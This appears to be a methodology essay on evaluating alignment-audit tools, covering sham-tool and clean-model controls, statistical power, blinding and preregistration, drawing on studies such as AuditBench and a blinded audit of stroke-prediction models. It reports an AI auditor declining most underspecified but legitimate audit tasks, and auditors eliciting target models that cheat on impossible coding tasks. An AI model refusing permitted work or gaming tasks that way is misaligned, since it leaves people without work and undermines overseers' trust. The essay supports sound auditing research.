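| The output reflects this model | Randomised control: the same method on a randomised network or features | The output looks much the same |
| The content of the output helped | Sham tool | Auditors do as well with the sham |
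| The tool adds to what is visible | Transcript-only baseline | A reader of the transcript does as well |
| The tool was worth using | Budget-matched black-box baseline | Questioning the model finds as much at the same cost |
| The idea was new | Guesses recorded before the tool runs | The idea is already on the list |
| The finding is specific | A clean model and a false-alarm rate | Auditors report the same problem in the clean model |

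Few studies need all six controls. A team choosing a method for next month's audit mainly needs the budget-matched baseline, because a tool is still useful to the team even if it helps only by making auditors try harder. A paper claiming that a tool reads a model's hidden aims also needs the randomised control, the sham tool and the clean model.

A control can support one claim and undermine another. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect whether a model had gone through supervised fine-tuning. The signal was very strong (z = −15.9), but just as strong when random directions replaced the SAE's learned ones (z = −16.4). Fine-tuning evidently leaves a trace, but the SAE's training did not help detect it.

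An untouched model lacks both the flaw and the extra training that a flawed model has had, so comparing the two doesn't separate the effects of each. *CleanScore* (2026) addresses this problem in a test for models whose training included a benchmark's questions. It compares models trained on arithmetic without any of the questions to models given the same training plus the questions, which separates the effect of the questions from that of the arithmetic training. In an alignment audit, the clean model should likewise have had similar fine-tuning without the hidden behaviour.

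### Building a sham tool

The simplest way to build a sham tool is to swap outputs between targets. Lukassen and colleagues used a derangement, a random reshuffling that leaves no output with its original target. Every auditor then gets genuine output of the usual length and style, but about the wrong model. In AuditBench, each behaviour appears in four models, so the swap must also be between models with different behaviours. Otherwise, the sham output could give the auditor the right answer.

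For a tool that answers questions, researchers can run the auditor's prompt on both models and give the tool the other model's activations. Both models need the same prompt because an auditor would soon notice if the tool's output described a different conversation.

Lists of features also need carefully chosen controls. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares its chosen features with random sets of the same size and the same spread over the model's layers, so the sets differ only in whether they match the concept.

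Even the wrapper around a message can carry information. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested warnings for AI agents whose tools had failed without an error message. A placebo group got the same warning slightly late, attached to a later result. Timely warnings raised task completion by only 0.9 percentage points over late ones (95 per cent range −4.4 to +6.1). Attaching a warning to every result raised completion by 14 points on one model and 21 on another, compared with no warnings. But in 9 of the 14 tasks gained on the second model, the agent began by calling a substitute tool that was named in the message's wrapper, not in the generic warning itself.

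A sham tool also has a trap. Output about the wrong model can mislead auditors, who then do worse than they would have done with no tool. False explanations had this effect in Pando, and honesty steering did in AuditBench. A harmful sham flatters the real tool, as these invented success rates show:

| Situation | No tool | Sham tool | Real tool | Real minus sham | Real minus none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
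| The content helps | 35% | 35% | 45% | +10 | +10 |
| The tool is useless and the sham misleads | 35% | 25% | 35% | +10 | 0 |
| Any output makes auditors work harder | 35% | 45% | 45% | 0 | +10 |

If a study compares a tool only with a sham version, the tool may do better because it helps or because the sham misleads the auditor. The study therefore also needs runs with no tool.

Researchers can make the sham less misleading by taking its output from the model before fine-tuning, so that it doesn't point to any planted behaviour. This output may be so bland that auditors guess it is a sham, so a careful study might include both versions of the sham.

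### Published audits with a sham arm

Alignment audits with a true sham arm are hard to find, although some may exist. The closest example seems to be an experiment in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026). An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 ran experiments to work out what individual parts of a small language model do. The small model's task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

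The researchers mixed the agent's experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy barely changed until shuffled results made up more than 70 per cent of the mixture, and then it fell sharply. The agent was therefore using the content of its tools' output. This was worth checking because Claude could also list the relevant parts and their functions from memory, presumably having learned them from the published research. But the task involved no hidden behaviour to find. The experiment also compared only different amounts of noise, without a condition in which the agent received no results, so it cannot show whether the shuffled results misled the agent or merely failed to help.

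In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave Petri-based auditors transcripts of the target model working on a related benchmark, in the hope that the auditors would learn its habits. The auditors were trying to get the target to cheat on impossible coding tasks. Cheating scores rose for all four pairs of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale.

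However, the auditors had also received the benchmark's abstract, and the abstract alone produced most of the increase. If the baseline had included no extra material, the whole increase would have been attributed to the transcripts. Transcripts from a different model would have provided a full sham control, and could have shown whether the remaining advantage came from information specific to the target model.

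### How many runs a study needs

Suppose auditors succeed 35 per cent of the time without a tool and 45 per cent with it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold, each arm needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent runs, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The answer here is 7.85 × 0.475 / 0.01, or about 373.

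AuditBench has 896 runs per tool, which looks like plenty. But runs on the same model are not independent, because some models are easy for every auditor and others are hard. If n is now the total number of runs, m the number per model and ρ the correlation between runs on the same model, the runs are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 56 models, 16 runs each and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the 896 runs count as 896/8.5, or about 105. If each arm used its own set of models, the smallest difference such a study could reliably detect would be about 19 points.

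Running each model more often would hardly help. Four runs per model would give as much information as 90 independent runs, and an unlimited number would give only as much as 112. Adding models would help, as long as they had different behaviours. AuditBench's 56 models share 14 behaviours, with 64 runs on each. If runs on the same behaviour were as correlated as runs on the same model, all 896 runs would give only as much information as about 28 independent runs.

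Testing every arm on the same models, as AuditBench does, recovers much of the lost precision. An easy model then raises the scores of both arms, and its easiness cancels out of the difference. Let k be the number of models and r the correlation between the models' true success rates in the two arms. Each arm is then worth about

k / [ρ(1 − r) + (1 − ρ)/m]

independent runs. With the same 56 models, 16 runs each and ρ = 0.5, this gives:

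| Correlation between arms (r) | Equivalent independent runs per arm | Smallest difference reliably detected | Chance of detecting 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate models) | 105 | 19 points | 32% |
| 0.5 | 199 | 14 points | 53% |
| 0.8 | 427 | 9 points | 85% |
| 0.9 | 689 | 7 points | 97% |

Researchers get this benefit only if they calculate the difference within each model before averaging over models. Repeated runs also become more useful. At r = 0.8, going from 4 to 16 runs per model raises the equivalent number from 249 to 427. The correlation will be lower when two tools suit different models, as Petri summaries and ordinary chat did in AuditBench, so researchers should estimate it in a pilot.

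The audit has to compare the tool with both the sham and no tool. Testing each comparison at the 2.5 per cent level keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5 per cent, but requires about 21 per cent more runs.

A study that finds no difference should report the smallest difference it could have detected. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* reports that the smallest effect one of its tests could detect was about three times the known effect of fine-tuning. That test's null result was therefore only weak evidence that there was no difference.

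### A blinded audit with clean models

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, November 2026) shows how much clean models can change a result. Liu and Yang started with eight models that predict how patients fare after a stroke, trained on data from a real clinical trial. They made three flawed copies of each. One underestimated the risk for some group of patients, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and one added an implausible jump in risk at a certain age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

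The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, examined each of the 32 models three times without knowing which were flawed. It could give a model data for invented patients and analyse the predictions, but could not inspect the model's internals. The instructions did not mention planted flaws, although they named the three kinds of problem to look for.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96 per cent. The three runs on each model always agreed, so ρ was 1 and the 72 runs counted as only 24 independent runs. The 95 per cent range is therefore fairly wide, from 80 to 99 per cent. A short program found all 24 flaws, though its programmers knew what kinds of flaw to expect and gave it a list of established risk factors.

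Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, and it averaged more problems per run on clean models (17.3) than on flawed ones (10.0). A study without clean models would have produced the 96 per cent figure but neither of these results.

Most of the extra reports described something real. Of the 1,089 that a program could check, 60 per cent failed a test that the researchers fixed in advance, mainly because the effect was real but small. About 15 per cent described something the researchers could not find in the model.

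The order of the reported problems was informative for flawed models, since the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. But some problem also comes first in the list for a clean model, and someone auditing a real model does not know whether it is flawed or clean. In clean models, the first problem listed passed the researchers' check in 6 runs, and in 11 runs it was something they could not find.

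The study tests an auditor, not an interpretability tool, but it includes a small white-box comparison. When Astra could also read the weights of two clean neural networks, its descriptions were hardly more accurate. Earlier the same month, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) had reported the same result with simulated patients. Astra recovered planted relationships as well from predictions alone as with the weights. These networks have at most 38,401 weights and take a short list of numbers as input, so they are much easier to explore by querying than a language model is.

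### Blinding, fixed rules and equal effort

Small details can break blinding. Before their first run on the stroke models, Liu and Yang noticed that their tool's error messages revealed the code that added the flaw. They fixed this and afterwards checked the tool calls for attempts to inspect the tool's implementation. A sham tool could be exposed similarly, for example by a file name that contains the wrong model's name.

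AI auditors are easier to blind than people because each run can start with no memory of earlier ones. As Sheshadri and colleagues point out, people cannot replay an auditing game once they know the answer. The judge should also be blinded and see only the auditor's final guesses, without any mention of tools. Researchers can check the blinding by asking each auditor at the end whether its tool seemed genuine.

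Preregistration means recording the hypotheses and scoring rules before the study begins. Liu and Yang predicted that at most 10 per cent of the reported problems would fail their check, but 60 per cent did. Because they had fixed the scoring rule in advance, readers can see that the more lenient classification came later. But they kept the plan in a private repository, so outsiders could not check it while the study was running.

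A fixed rule can invalidate a whole audit. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) required its method to identify the main feature used by classifiers that had been made to depend on a known one. The method failed all four tests in which that feature was a bluish-white veil over the skin, so by the study's own rule the audit did not count. The control was at fault, because the veil was so rare that the images chosen to represent it differed much more in their blood vessels than in the veil itself. The method passed with a better-matched set of controls.

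Every arm also needs equally good instructions. In the study with simulated patients, Liu and Yang first gave Astra a one-sentence system prompt, and without tools it declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks because the requests were not fully specified. With a paragraph telling it to make reasonable choices and continue, it declined none of 24. If only the tool arm had received that paragraph, the tool would have appeared to make a huge difference.

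Researchers should test any change to the instructions on clean models as well. When Liu and Yang added a sentence defining what counts as a distortion, Astra still found the planted distortion in 2 of 3 runs, but its false alarms on the clean network rose from 0 of 3 runs to 3 of 3.

If researchers put more effort into one side of a comparison, it should be the side they expect to lose. Karvonen and colleagues put extra work into the prompts for their tool arms, which makes their finding of no uplift more convincing. Researchers who claim uplift should put the extra work into the baseline. The baseline also needs the same budget as the method being tested. In *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), small coding models received several kinds of feedback on their failed programs, but no kind of feedback did better than generating new attempts with the same amount of output.

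### Baselines that leave no room

If auditors succeed 95 per cent of the time without a tool, the tool can add at most 5 percentage points. Detecting a rise from 95 to 98 per cent takes about 585 independent runs per arm. The stroke models have this problem because the simple program already found every flaw.

Very low baselines are also a problem. Slater and colleagues found that giving auditors a real codebase reduced cheating in two auditor-target pairs. The other two pairs had almost no cheating to begin with, so they could not show a reduction.

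A pilot can identify models on which the baseline succeeds perhaps 30 to 70 per cent of the time. The main study must then run the baseline again, because its failures in the pilot may have been partly due to chance, and comparing the tool with those failures would exaggerate the uplift.

### Cost, urgency and unknown answers

Control arms cost little to run with AI auditors. Four arms (no tool, sham, tool, and black-box), each with 16 runs on 56 models, require 3,584 investigations. Karvonen and colleagues paid up to $2 per investigation in CHIVE, and at that price the four arms would cost about $7,200. Zhong and colleagues tried 78 versions of their agent for about $600. Human auditors cost far more. Building new model organisms does too, which is a good reason to share them.

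Control arms with a sham tool belong in studies of the tool itself, which researchers can run beforehand on model organisms, because nobody should give an auditor a sham tool or hold back a real one when a model may be dangerous and its release is close. During the real audit, a second set of agents can work without the tool while the main team uses everything it has. Auditors should follow up a serious lead wherever it came from, and can decide later which tool deserves credit.

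The hardest objection is that nobody knows the right answer for a real model. Auditors can partly address this by testing individual findings with edited prompts, as CHIVE does. They can also plant a known behaviour in a copy of the model and check whether their methods find it. Missing it would be a clear warning, but finding it would not prove that the methods can find behaviours that arose naturally.

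It is harder to count false alarms when auditing a real model, because no version of it is certain to be free of problems. The same difficulty affects benchmarks. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks their base model already had, so an auditor's "wrong" guess may describe a real problem. Someone has to test such guesses before counting them as false alarms.

### The minimum for a real model

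An audit of a real model can do without a sham arm, but it can still report:

- the explanations that the auditors, or a language model, proposed before seeing any tool output
- what the same investigator concludes from the same transcripts without the tool
- how often the tool gives the same kind of finding for ordinary transcripts, or for an earlier version of the model
- how many leads the auditors followed, and how many held up when they changed the prompt or the activations
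- the queries, computation and time that each condition used

If auditors have time for only one baseline, it should probably be the investigator without the tool. The transcripts and instructions already exist, so they only have to run the investigator again with the tool switched off.
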